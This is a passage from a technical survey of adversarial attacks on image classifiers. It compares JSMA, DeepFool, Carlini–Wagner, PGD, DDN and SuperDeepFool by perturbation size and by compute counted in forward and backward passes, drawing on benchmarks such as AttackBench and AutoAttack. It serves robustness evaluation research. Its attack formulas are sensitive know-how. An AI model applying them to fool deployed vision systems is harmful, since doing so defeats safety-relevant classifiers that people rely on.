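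Carlini and Wagner fix this by differentiating the softmax output instead. At this scale the softmax gradient vanishes, so they first divide the logits by T, which leaves the order of the classes unchanged. They also replace the product of α and β with the difference α − β, and they find that they can then choose one pixel per round instead of a pair without losing accuracy. The rule for choosing the pixel is

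$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left( 2\,\frac{\partial \hat{F}_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_{j} \frac{\partial \hat{F}_j}{\partial x_p} \right)$$

where $\hat{F}$ is the softmax output after the division. They stop there, but the rule simplifies further. The sum runs over all classes, whose probabilities add up to 1, so it is always zero. The attacker is simply choosing the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. That is the one-coordinate step from the ℓ1 formula, taken over and over (as printed, only for pixels that should get brighter). With it, Carlini and Wagner reached the target class on 96.4% of attempts against distilled MNIST networks, changing 36.4 pixels on average.

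Ji and colleagues describe the attack slightly differently. In their version, the attacker still flips two components per round and chooses them by the absolute value of α − β. They also write that the attacker amplifies the input to the softmax, though their formula correctly divides it by the temperature.

### DeepFool: repeated projection onto the nearest boundary

JSMA limits how many pixels change, whereas *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label to any other. For a linear classifier with two classes, this perturbation is the perpendicular from x to the boundary, which takes one step. For a real network, DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, takes that step, and repeats from the new point.

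With more than two classes, there is a boundary to consider for every wrong class. Let $f_k$ be the score of class k, let $k_0$ be the original label, and let $x_i$ be the input after i rounds. For each wrong class k, the attacker computes

$$w_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{k_0}(x_i), \qquad d_k = \frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_{k_0}(x_i)|}{\|w_k\|_2}$$

where $d_k$ is the estimated distance to the boundary with class k. The attacker picks the class with the smallest distance and moves that far in the direction of its $w_k$, so one round of DeepFool is essentially one run of Huang's ℓ2 attack on the class scores. The nearest class can change from one round to the next, because the attacker recomputes all the distances. Replacing the ℓ2 norm of $w_k$ with another dual norm gives versions for other distortion measures, and the ℓ∞ version repeats a sign step.

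The rounds stop as soon as the label changes. In practice they often approach the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end to push the input across. They note that with two classes, the procedure amounts to Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.

On the saturating example, DeepFool behaves as follows:

| Round | Gradient used | Step length | Total gain |
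|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, −2, 2, −1) | 0.180 | 0.7341 |
| 2 | (1.696, −2, 2, −1) | 0.048 | 0.8955 |
| 3 | (1.317, −2, 2, −1) | 0.001 | 0.899998 |

After three rounds the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.226, or 0.231 with the final 2% added. Both are shorter than the 0.238 needed in the original direction, but the shortest perturbation that gains 0.9 has a length of 0.215. DeepFool misses it because each round computes the shortest step from the current point and does not revise earlier steps. The first step raised the first coordinate by 0.144, already more than the 0.122 in the shortest perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the minimum, although they found its perturbations very small in practice.

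### L-BFGS and the penalty approach

To find a truly minimal perturbation, an attacker has to keep its total size in view throughout the search. The first attack on deep networks already did this. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes the network predict a chosen label t while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The requirement that the label be t is hard to handle directly, so they moved it into the quantity to minimise:

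$$\min_r \; c\,|r| + L(x + r, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0, 1]^m$$

The first term penalises large perturbations, and the second penalises perturbations that don't make the network predict t. The constant c sets the balance between them. Szegedy and colleagues solved this problem for different values of c with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that estimates curvature from successive gradients. Their attack is therefore one of the few nonlinear attacks whose rounds use more than a linear approximation.

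"Intriguing properties of neural networks" describes the search as looking for the smallest c that works. But c multiplies the size of the perturbation, so the largest c that works gives the smallest perturbation. This penalty method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but neural networks aren't convex, so the result is an approximation.

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial inputs for every sample they tried on every network they studied. On two small MNIST networks, adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable to people, but they were still classified correctly about half the time.

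### The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack

Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty approach but reconsidered each of its parts. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|r\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t, \; -\kappa \right)$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class i at x + r. (The constant c now multiplies the second term, so a larger value puts more weight on success.) With κ = 0, the second term falls to zero when the target draws level with its strongest rival, and after that the attacker only has the size of the perturbation left to reduce. With a larger κ, the search keeps pushing until the target leads by κ, which gives an adversarial input that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

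They chose the logit difference after testing seven candidate loss functions on MNIST. It succeeded on every randomly chosen target, while $\max(0.5 - \sigma_t, 0)$, which is zero once the target's probability $\sigma_t$ reaches one half, succeeded on only 55%. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its perturbations were about 25% larger on average.

A single constant c sets the weight of the misclassification loss against the penalty on size, and it has to suit the whole search. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. A loss based on that probability needs an enormous c to move the search off the flat part, and the average value chosen was about a million. Once the curve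 steepens, the same c makes the loss far outweigh the size penalty, and the search heads for any perturbation that works. The logit difference has a slope of similar size throughout, so one value of c can balance the two terms for the whole search.

The saturating example shows the effect of c. Let the second term be the gain the target still needs, which is 0.9 minus the gain so far, or zero once the target has drawn level. At c = 0.1, the minimum of the combined quantity has a gain of only 0.80, so the attack fails. In theory, the minimum for any c above about 0.12 is the shortest successful perturbation, with a length of 0.215, because the second term contributes nothing beyond the boundary. In practice, gradient descent takes greedier first steps when c is large and can settle on a worse perturbation. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1,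 and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced longer perturbations. They therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value.

Keeping pixels within range caused a different problem. If the attacker clips the image after every step, the clipping interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. If the clipping happens inside the loss function instead, a pixel that has gone far beyond the limit has a gradient of zero, so the search can't tell that it should come back. Carlini and Wagner avoid clipping by writing the image in terms of a new variable w:

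$$x + r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right)$$

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so the attacker can change w freely. Each round is a gradient step on w using Adam, an optimiser that averages recent gradients and adjusts the step size for each coordinate.

The attack runs for a set number of rounds at each value of c (10,000 rounds at each of 20 values in the tests of loss functions). Unlike JSMA and DeepFool, it continues after its first success, because the perturbation can usually still shrink. To avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum, Carlini and Wagner also start from several random points near the original image, no further from it than the best adversarial input found so far.

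The perturbations are so small that the final rounding to 8-bit pixel values can undo them. When that happens, the attacker repairs the image by trying changes to one pixel value at a time. FGSM at ε = 0.1 rarely has this problem, since its changes are much larger than the rounding error.

### The basic iterative method and PGD

A fixed-budget attacker has no constant to tune. The limit on the perturbation is known in advance, and enforcing it takes one simple operation after each step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method as FGSM applied many times with a small step α:

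$$x_{n+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left( x_n + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_n, y)\right) \right), \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. With pixels from 0 to 255, the attack changed each pixel by α = 1 per round and ran for ε + 4 or 1.25ε rounds, whichever was smaller. That gives 10 rounds for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel can reach a limit of 8 in eight rounds, and the extra rounds let some pixels reverse direction. The attack runs for the full number of rounds whether or not the label has changed.

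Unlike FGSM, the method can reverse a coordinate's direction when it has moved too far. Suppose the attacker in the saturating example has an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4. FGSM moves every coordinate by 0.4 and gains 2.32, but the first coordinate overshoots 0.25, the point past which raising it lowers the gain. Four rounds with α = 0.1 also move the other coordinates by 0.4, but the first goes to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, where the slope has changed sign, and then returns to 0.2. The total gain is 2.48, close to the maximum of 2.5, and smaller steps would bring it closer.

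Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with the iterative method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 classifier. The iterative method caused more errors when ε was below 48 but didn't improve beyond that. FGSM kept causing more errors as ε grew, and accuracy was close to zero at ε = 128. They attribute this to changes so large that even people can't recognise the image. The iterative perturbations were much finer and left the image intact.

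The *iterative least-likely class method* adapts this approach for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another, so the attacker instead picks the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the image and takes sign steps that lower the loss on that label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update. Mądry and colleagues observed that a repeated sign step followed by clipping is PGD, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, applied to the negative loss. "Projection" means moving to the nearest allowed point, which is what clipping does for an ℓ∞ limit. In their experiments, they started PGD from random points within the limit instead of from x, and restarted it many times.

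Because the loss is a complicated function of the perturbation, a search by small steps could get trapped in poor local maxima. To find out how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The loss rose quickly, levelled off, and ended at nearly the same value from every start. The endpoints were about as far apart as random points within the limit. Apparently there are many good perturbations in different places, and PGD reliably finds one of them.

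They conjectured from this evidence that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. They conceded that an isolated maximum with a far higher loss might exist. But 100,000 attempts failed to find one, which suggests that another attacker who follows gradients would also have trouble. The conjecture goes beyond their measurements, which used the cross-entropy loss on a small number of images from two simple datasets.

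### Attacks that move the limit

PGD is simple because the attacker can always project a perturbation back within a size limit. The minimum-norm problem has no such projection because its constraint is on the network's prediction, so L-BFGS and the Carlini–Wagner attack need a penalty and a search for its constant c. The search is slow partly because the best c varies so much between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST and found that the best c ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$ across images, a factor of 65,536.

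Their own attack, DDN, removes the constant by turning the minimum-norm problem into a fixed-budget problem whose budget changes every round. The attacker keeps a running perturbation and a current length ε, which starts at 1. In each round they

1. compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current input, rescale it to a length of α, and add it to the perturbation;
2. multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current input already fools the network, or by 1 + γ if it doesn't;
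3. rescale the whole perturbation to length ε, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

The attacker uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction, and adjusts its length using a yes-or-no test of whether the perturbation works. After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker returns the shortest perturbation that worked.

Decoupling the two also solves the problem Carlini and Wagner had with cross-entropy. The loss can still grow by several orders of magnitude during the search, but it is no longer weighed against a penalty on size, and rescaling the gradient keeps that growth from affecting the step length. Rony and colleagues could therefore keep the ordinary training loss and still find perturbations comparable in length to those from the Carlini–Wagner attack, in as few as 100 rounds.

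Near the best perturbation, the length ε alternates between just too short and just long enough. Growing it in one round and shrinking it in the next multiplies ε by (1 + γ)(1 − γ) = 1 − γ². With γ = 0.05, each such pair of rounds shortens the perturbation by 0.25%, so the search is finer than its 5% steps. PGD, in contrast, would use the whole budget even if half of it were enough.

The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) follows a similar plan and also adapts the distortion limit as it runs. ℓ0 attacks have a further difficulty, because the gradient of the pixel count is zero wherever it exists and so can't be used to choose which pixels to restore. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack works around this by finding some pixels in each round that have little effect on the output and freezing them at their original values. σ-zero (ICLR 2025) replaces the count with a smooth approximation. For example,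 $r_i^2/(r_i^2 + \sigma)$ is zero for an unchanged pixel and close to 1 for a pixel whose squared change $r_i^2$ is much larger than the small constant σ. The sum over all pixels is close to the ℓ0 value, but has a slope that gradient descent can follow.

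## What one adversarial input costs to compute

Nearly all the computation in an attack goes into forward and backward passes. Other steps, such as taking the sign of a gradient or clipping pixels, need little computation by comparison, except for JSMA's search over pairs of pixels.

### The price of a backward pass

For a layer that multiplies its input by an m × n weight matrix, the forward pass takes mn multiplications. Carrying derivatives back through the layer requires multiplying by the transposed matrix, which takes another mn. Training also requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which takes a further mn, but an attacker doesn't change the weights and can skip this step. A backward pass therefore takes about as much computation as a forward pass in an attack, and about twice as much in training.

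Melamed and colleagues assume that a forward pass and a backward pass take equal time, and the timings in AttackBench roughly agree. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Cinà and colleagues ran DDN for 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes in 260 seconds. FAB, another iterative minimum-norm attack, took 270 seconds for 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes. If the passes took up nearly all of the running time in both cases, a backward pass took about 1.2 times as long as a forward pass.

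One backward pass gives the gradient of a single number, such as a loss that combines every class output. The Jacobian has one row per class, and each row needs its own backward pass, so computing the Jacobian once takes 10 backward passes on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet.

### Passes per attack

The table counts the passes needed to produce one candidate. It leaves out the final forward pass that checks whether the candidate works.

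| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | any K | 2 |
| Huang's attack | 1 | K | K = 10 | 11 |
| PGD, k rounds | k | k | k = 10 | 20 |
| DeepFool, k rounds | k | kK | k = 3, K = 10 | 33 |
| JSMA, k rounds | k | 2k | k = 56 | 168 |
| Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, k rounds for each of b constants | bk | bk | k = 10,000, b = 20 | 400,000 |

FGSM takes less computation than PGD only because it runs fewer rounds. The 2018 claim about computation is harder to support for Huang's attack, because Ji and colleagues call an attack linear if it computes the gradient or the Jacobian once, as though both took the same amount of computation. Huang's attack takes as much computation as five or six rounds of PGD when there are ten classes, and 1,001 passes, equivalent to 500 rounds, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

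An attacker can reduce this computation by differentiating only the most probable classes, at the risk of missing the nearest class. DeepFool faces the same computation in every round, and people who run it on ImageNet evidently limit the classes too. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports an average of 23 gradient computations per image for DeepFool on an ImageNet network, far too few for even one full Jacobian.

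JSMA needs fewer passes than its definition suggests. The attacker can get α, the target's derivative, from one backward pass and the derivative of the sum over all classes from another. Subtracting α from the second derivative gives β, the summed derivative of the other classes. With softmax outputs, β equals −α, so one backward pass is enough. Assuming ten classes, code that computes the whole Jacobian would need 616 passes for the 56 rounds in the table.

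The pass count excludes JSMA's pair search, which compares n(n − 1)/2 pairs of coordinates in every round. That is about 4.7 million pairs for a CIFAR-10 image and 11.3 billion for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Carlini and Wagner's one-pixel version searches only n numbers instead. AttackBench includes JSMA in its list of attacks but gives no compute measurements for it, and JSMA is not among the six ℓ0 implementations in its results.

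The figure of 400,000 passes for the Carlini–Wagner attack comes from the settings Carlini and Wagner used to test loss functions, and later researchers have often used fewer. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues counted 90,000 gradients per image on CIFAR-10, compared with one for FGSM.

### One gradient, many step sizes

An attacker who wants the smallest ε for which FGSM works can reuse one gradient for every ε they test, because the gradient at x doesn't depend on ε. Each test takes one forward pass, so testing 20 values takes 21 forward passes and 1 backward pass, including the two passes that compute the gradient. The tests don't depend on one another, so the attacker can run them in one batch.

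The attacker can also test ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps at several lengths without another backward pass.

PGD allows no such reuse of gradients across values of ε. Changing ε changes where the attack clips the perturbation, and therefore the points at which it computes gradients. Trying 20 values of ε with ten rounds each takes 200 backward passes.

Software doesn't always reuse the gradient. When Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest successful FGSM step, the benchmark recorded 40 forward and 20 backward passes. These counts are consistent with 20 trials that each recomputed the same gradient and then checked the result. Computing the gradient once would have reduced the total from 60 passes to 22.

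### AttackBench: many attacks under one limit

The pass table shows how much computation an attack takes but not how good the resulting perturbation is. To compare both, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-based attacks under the same limit of 2,000 passes per image. They attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set on five networks and 5,000 ImageNet images on four, with one undefended network in each group. All attacks were untargeted, and nearly all used their default settings.

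The benchmark wraps each network in code that counts the passes. Once an attack has used its 2,000 passes, the wrapper returns a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but gets no more useful information. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation found at any point, because some programs return their last attempt even when an earlier one was better.

Cinà and colleagues ran each fixed-budget attack at several budgets. They doubled or halved ε until they had one budget that failed and one that succeeded, then narrowed the gap by binary search. For PGD, the recorded 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes are consistent with ten runs of 99 rounds.

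Their "optimality" score compares an attack's perturbations with the smallest that any attack in the benchmark found. They define it through areas under a curve of accuracy against ε, which amounts to

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \max(\varepsilon_0 - d_i,\, 0)}{\sum_i (\varepsilon_0 - d_i^*)}$$

where the sums run over the images that the network classifies correctly, $d_i$ is the size of the smallest perturbation the attack found for image i, $d_i^*$ is the smallest that any attack found, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest of the $d_i^*$. An attack that always matches the best known perturbation scores 100%. The score for a norm is the average over the networks.

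Suppose three images have best known distances of 1, 2 and 4, so that $\varepsilon_0 = 4$ and the denominator is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. An attack scores 85% if its perturbations are all 25% too large, and 40% if they are all twice as large as necessary, because only the first image then contributes. The score is therefore not a ratio of sizes. It also differs from the success rate. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, FGSM eventually caused an error on 99.8% of images but scored only 56.2.

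These are the average scores on CIFAR-10:

| Norm | One-step attack | Passes | Best attack | Score of the best | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 62.9 | 60 | targeted APGD | 97.6 | 1,213 |
| ℓ2 | 37.9 | 61 | DDN | 92.9 | 1,996 |
| ℓ1 | 28.0 | 60 | PDPGD | 93.2 | 1,990 |

APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and the targeted version tries several wrong classes in turn. PDPGD is an iterative minimum-norm attack. Ordinary PGD scored 93.2 under ℓ∞, using 1,990 passes. FGSM uses about 97% fewer passes than PGD but produces noticeably larger perturbations. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1, the reduction in passes is the same, but the loss of quality is far greater.

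A few scores in the appendix don't fit the definition. One library's version of APGD made a single forward pass and no backward passes on the undefended network. Its success rate was 5.2%, about the same as the network's error rate without any attack. Its listed score is 66, but by the definition it should be close to zero. The scores are more trustworthy for attacks that nearly always cause an error, such as those in the table above.

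The benchmark also lists times in seconds, most likely for a batch of 128 images. If so, PGD's 282 seconds is about 2.2 seconds per image, and the fastest FGSM takes 0.06 seconds per image. The 282 seconds can't be for one image, because APGD took about 10 seconds for nearly 1,600 passes when Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time. It can't be for all 10,000 test images either, since that would mean about 20 million image passes in under five minutes on one graphics card from 2017.

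Running time also depends heavily on the implementation. Five libraries ran FGSM on the undefended network with almost identical pass counts and the same score, but their times ranged from 7.8 to 31.9 seconds. Under ℓ2, the original DeepFool code took 33 seconds and a later version took 21, even though the original used 28 passes per image and the later version used 161. This would be expected if the original code handles images one at a time.

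### When more passes buy a worse result

The averages suggest a simple trade of computation for quality. The results for individual networks are messier. Here are three attacks under ℓ∞, with the number of passes in brackets:

| CIFAR-10 network | FGSM | Trust-region attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 56.2 (60) | 84.9 (24) | 67.0 (95) |
| certified defence | 84.1 (60) | 88.1 (147) | 79.5 (201) |
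| confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 62.1 (60) | 77.6 (20) | 27.0 (73) |
| gradient obfuscation | 51.8 (60) | 64.1 (295) | 0.9 (790) |
| adversarial training with augmented data | 60.3 (60) | 92.1 (171) | 59.7 (123) |

The trust-region attack is a nonlinear attack that adjusts the length of each step according to how accurate the local approximation has been. The table gives the better of its two settings. On two of the five networks, it used fewer passes than FGSM and still found much smaller perturbations. It used fewer passes partly because FGSM recomputes gradients it could reuse, but even with reuse FGSM would need 22 passes, against 20 and 24 for the trust-region attack. So the claim that linear attacks take less compute holds for a single attempt at a set ε, where FGSM needs only two passes. For an attacker who wants a small perturbation, a few well-chosen rounds can be a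 better use of compute.

DeepFool did worse than FGSM on four of the five networks despite using more passes. The comparison isn't quite fair to DeepFool, because FGSM benefited from the search over step sizes. Cinà and colleagues ran DeepFool just once, since it is a minimum-norm attack and supposedly finds the right size by itself. Under ℓ2, DeepFool beat the one-step attack on every network except the one with obfuscated gradients, where it scored 0.9 against 38.6. That result pulls DeepFool's average down to 40.6, barely above the one-step attack's 37.9.

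Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations tend to be too long and to point in a poor direction. When they shrank the perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images step by step, the success rate dropped sharply only at around 90% of the original length. At the end of the shortest ℓ2 perturbation, the gradient should be parallel to the perturbation, giving a cosine of 1 between them. DeepFool's average cosine was 0.14 on one modern network and 0.21 on another.

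Their own attack, SuperDeepFool, adds one operation. After DeepFool reaches the boundary, the attacker computes the gradient w there (the difference between the two classes' gradients) and replaces the perturbation with its projection onto w:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r \cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

If the shortened perturbation no longer works, DeepFool continues from there. In the saturating four-coordinate example, DeepFool's perturbation had a length of 0.226. One projection and a few more DeepFool steps reduced this to 0.220, and a second projection reduced it to 0.217, compared with the shortest possible length of 0.215.

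On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, they report these results:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Median ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 14 | 0.26 |
| SuperDeepFool | 25 | 0.09 |
| DDN | 100 | 0.13 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 90,000 | 0.12 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack used 3,600 times as many gradients as SuperDeepFool and produced a somewhat larger perturbation. On a robustly trained MNIST network, it caused errors on only 4.63% of images with 90,000 gradients each, while SuperDeepFool succeeded on all of them with 52. SuperDeepFool's inventors made these measurements and took the competing attack's settings from an earlier paper, so they warrant some caution. AttackBench's results don't cover SuperDeepFool, but Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues include it in *AttackBenchLib*, a later software version of the benchmark, so anyone can test it under the common limit.

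Two implementations of the same attack can differ more than two different attacks do. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with augmented data, two libraries' versions of ℓ2 PGD scored 86.4 and 29.4 with 1,990 passes each. Cinà and colleagues traced some of the gaps to their causes. The ART library restarts APGD from five random points by default, where the original code uses one. Under ℓ1, this used up the passes before the search could reach small budgets, and the score fell from 90.9 to about 26. On ImageNet, one version of APGD scored 97 under ℓ∞ and another 39.1, and the loss function was the main difference they noted. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini–Wagner attack use two backward passes to compute the gradient of the difference between two logits, though one is enough.

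*AttackBench* also reports that nearly all of the best attacks rescale the gradient or take its sign, so the length of a step doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size, and few use more elaborate optimisers such as Adam. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), warns against using off-the-shelf attack code without validating it, especially in safety-critical or regulatory work. A weak score for a nonlinear attack may therefore reflect its code or settings, and checking this requires a second implementation.

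### Making a strong evaluation cheaper

Researchers who want to know how robust a network is usually run several attacks and count an image as safe only if it survives them all. The standard set is AutoAttack. Melamed and colleagues added up its passes and compared them with those of MALT, their method of choosing target classes by linear approximation:

| Component | Forward passes | Backward passes |
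|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack: untargeted APGD | 100 | 100 |
| AutoAttack: APGD on nine target classes | 900 | 900 |
| AutoAttack: FAB on nine target classes | 1,827 | 900 |
| AutoAttack: Square, which uses no gradients | 5,000 | 0 |
| **AutoAttack in total** | **7,827** | **1,900** |
| MALT: scoring 100 candidate classes | 0 | 100 |
| MALT: APGD on the best nine | 900 | 900 |
| **MALT in total** | **900** | **1,000** |

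For an image that withstands every attack, AutoAttack needs 9,727 passes and MALT needs 1,900. In timed runs, MALT was about five times as fast on ImageNet and about three and a half times as fast on CIFAR-100. The gain is smaller on CIFAR-100 because more images are fooled early there, and AutoAttack skips its remaining attacks once one has succeeded.

On all nine robust networks, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did. On eight of them, it also succeeded on a few more, which lowered accuracy by at most another 0.07 percentage points.

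At least on Swin-L, practically all of MALT's speed-up comes from leaving out three of AutoAttack's four attacks, rather than from near-linearity. Leaving them out saves nearly 8,000 passes, while choosing classes takes only 100. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 59.90%, only slightly lower than targeted APGD did alone when aimed at the nine most probable classes. MALT's choice of classes makes up for this small loss in strength. The network's accuracy was exactly the same when MALT scored all 1,000 classes instead of 100.

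Leaving out Square could be riskier on networks that aren't robustly trained. Square uses no gradients, so it can expose a defence that only makes gradients useless to an attacker, and tests on robustly trained networks don't cover that case.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reduced the computation AutoAttack needs by replacing targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool. Across six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the average number of gradients per image ranged from 721 to 1,469 before the change and from 432 to 715 after it. Accuracy under attack was similar on some networks and lower on others. On an undefended network, the unmodified AutoAttack needed only 209 gradients per image because it succeeded on nearly every image at the start.

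## Why the two families measure distortion differently

The third claim from 2018 is that linear attacks often measure distortion by ℓ∞, while nonlinear attacks minimise ℓ1 or ℓ2. The best step under each norm comes from the same gradient, so computation can't explain the preference for ℓ∞. But some steps work better than others when the linear approximation is wrong, and some norms are much easier than others to reduce by gradient descent.

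### One gradient serves ℓ1 worst

The ℓ1 formula puts the whole perturbation on one coordinate, so its success depends on how the score responds to a single large change. In the saturating example, the true gain is $g \cdot r - 8r_1^2$ with g = (4, −2, 2, −1). The ℓ1 attacker changes only the first coordinate, which is the one that saturates, and can't gain the required 0.9.

That example is unfair to ℓ1, because all the curvature is in one coordinate. For a fairer test, let every coordinate have the same curvature, so that the gain is $g \cdot r - 4\|r\|_2^2$. These are the step sizes needed to gain 0.9:

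| Norm | Linear approximation | First coordinate saturates | Even curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.130 |
| ℓ2 | 0.18 | 0.238 | 0.218 |
| ℓ1 | 0.225 | no step works | 0.342 |

When curvature is the same in every direction, the ℓ1 step has to grow by 52%, the ℓ∞ step by 30% and the ℓ2 step by 21%. The ℓ2 step grows least because curvature reduces the gain in proportion to the step's squared ℓ2 length, and the ℓ2 step has the smallest ℓ2 length for a given linear gain.

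ℓ1 does much worse when there are more coordinates. Suppose an image has n pixels, every slope has size m, and curvature costs the attacker $k\|r\|_2^2$. For a linear gain of c, an ℓ1 attacker changes one pixel by c/m and loses $kc^2/m^2$. An ℓ∞ attacker changes every pixel by c/(nm) and loses $kc^2/(nm^2)$, which is n times less. For an MNIST digit, n is 784. The calculation assumes that the pixels don't interact, and spreading the change helps less if altering many pixels together flattens the score.

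This rules out ℓ1 for most one-step attacks, but it doesn't favour ℓ∞ over ℓ2. The choice between them seems to have been based on perception. Goodfellow and colleagues justified ℓ∞ by the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) explain FGSM's norm in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* by saying that an equal change to every pixel models perception better.

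### The pixel range

Pixel limits also weaken the ℓ1 step most. A common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, but on a scale from 0 to 1 no pixel can change by more than 1, so an attacker can't use the whole budget on one coordinate.

In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) derive the best step under both the ℓ1 budget and the pixel range (the "box"). The attacker ranks the coordinates by the size of their slopes, pushes each in turn to the end of its range, and stops when the budget runs out. If the pixel values are uniformly random, a coordinate can move by half the range on average, so a budget of 12 changes about 25 of the 3,072 coordinates.

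This step needs only one gradient, so a one-step ℓ1 attack is possible. But it pushes nearly all of those 25 coordinates to the end of their range, often far beyond where the derivatives at x are reliable.

The one-coordinate step is a problem for iterative attackers too. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call the ℓ1 version of PGD inefficient because each round updates only one coordinate. According to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), the attack can also get stuck, because an attacker may keep choosing the same pixel after that pixel has reached its limit.

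Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE, an ℓ1 attack that makes equal-sized changes to all coordinates with slopes above a chosen percentile, except those that can't move further. Croce and Hein's attack starts by changing a fifth of all coordinates per round and changes fewer as the search proceeds.

PGD also has to bring the perturbation back within the distortion budget and the pixel range after each step. Clipping is enough under ℓ∞, but not under ℓ1. Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the ℓ1 budget first and then clipped to the pixel range, which can leave part of the budget unused.

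Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 budget is 0.5, and a step would raise them by 0.6 and 0.2. Projecting onto the budget reduces the changes to 0.45 and 0.05. Clipping to the maximum pixel value of 1 then cuts the first change to 0.1, for a total of 0.15. The nearest point within both limits changes the pixels by 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.3. Croce and Hein showed that finding this point takes essentially no more time, and using it improved almost every ℓ1 attack they tried.

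### Norms that a repeated search can reduce

An attacker who minimises distortion over many rounds needs a measure that gradient descent can reduce, and squared ℓ2 length is the easiest. Its derivative with respect to $r_i$ is $2r_i$, so each descent step shrinks every coordinate in proportion to its size. It is also smooth everywhere, which suits optimisers such as L-BFGS and Adam. The ℓ2 norm also measures the straight-line distance to the boundary, which DeepFool estimates in each round.

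Greedy attacks favour ℓ0 because limiting the number of rounds also limits the number of changed pixels. If the attacker picks two new pixels in each round, for example, ten rounds change at most twenty pixels. A one-step attacker could change the k pixels with the largest slopes all at once, but without seeing how each large change affects the slopes of the others.

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack freezes pixels one at a time. At each step, they run their ℓ2 attack on the remaining pixels and multiply each pixel's change by its slope, which estimates how much the pixel contributes. They freeze the pixel that contributes least, and stop when the ℓ2 attack fails. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, the ℓ0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the softmax version of JSMA and 56 for the logit version.

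ℓ∞ is awkward to minimise because it depends only on the largest change, so its derivative with respect to every other coordinate is zero. Suppose an attacker has changed two coordinates by 0.50 and 0.49. In each round, the misclassification term pushes both up by 0.02, and the penalty on ℓ∞ pulls the larger one down by 0.04. After one round the changes are 0.48 and 0.51, and after two they are 0.50 and 0.49 again. Carlini and Wagner ran into this kind of oscillation when they tried plain gradient descent on ℓ∞.

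Their remedy is to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

$$\min_r \; c \cdot h(x + r) + \sum_i \max(|r_i| - \tau, \, 0)$$

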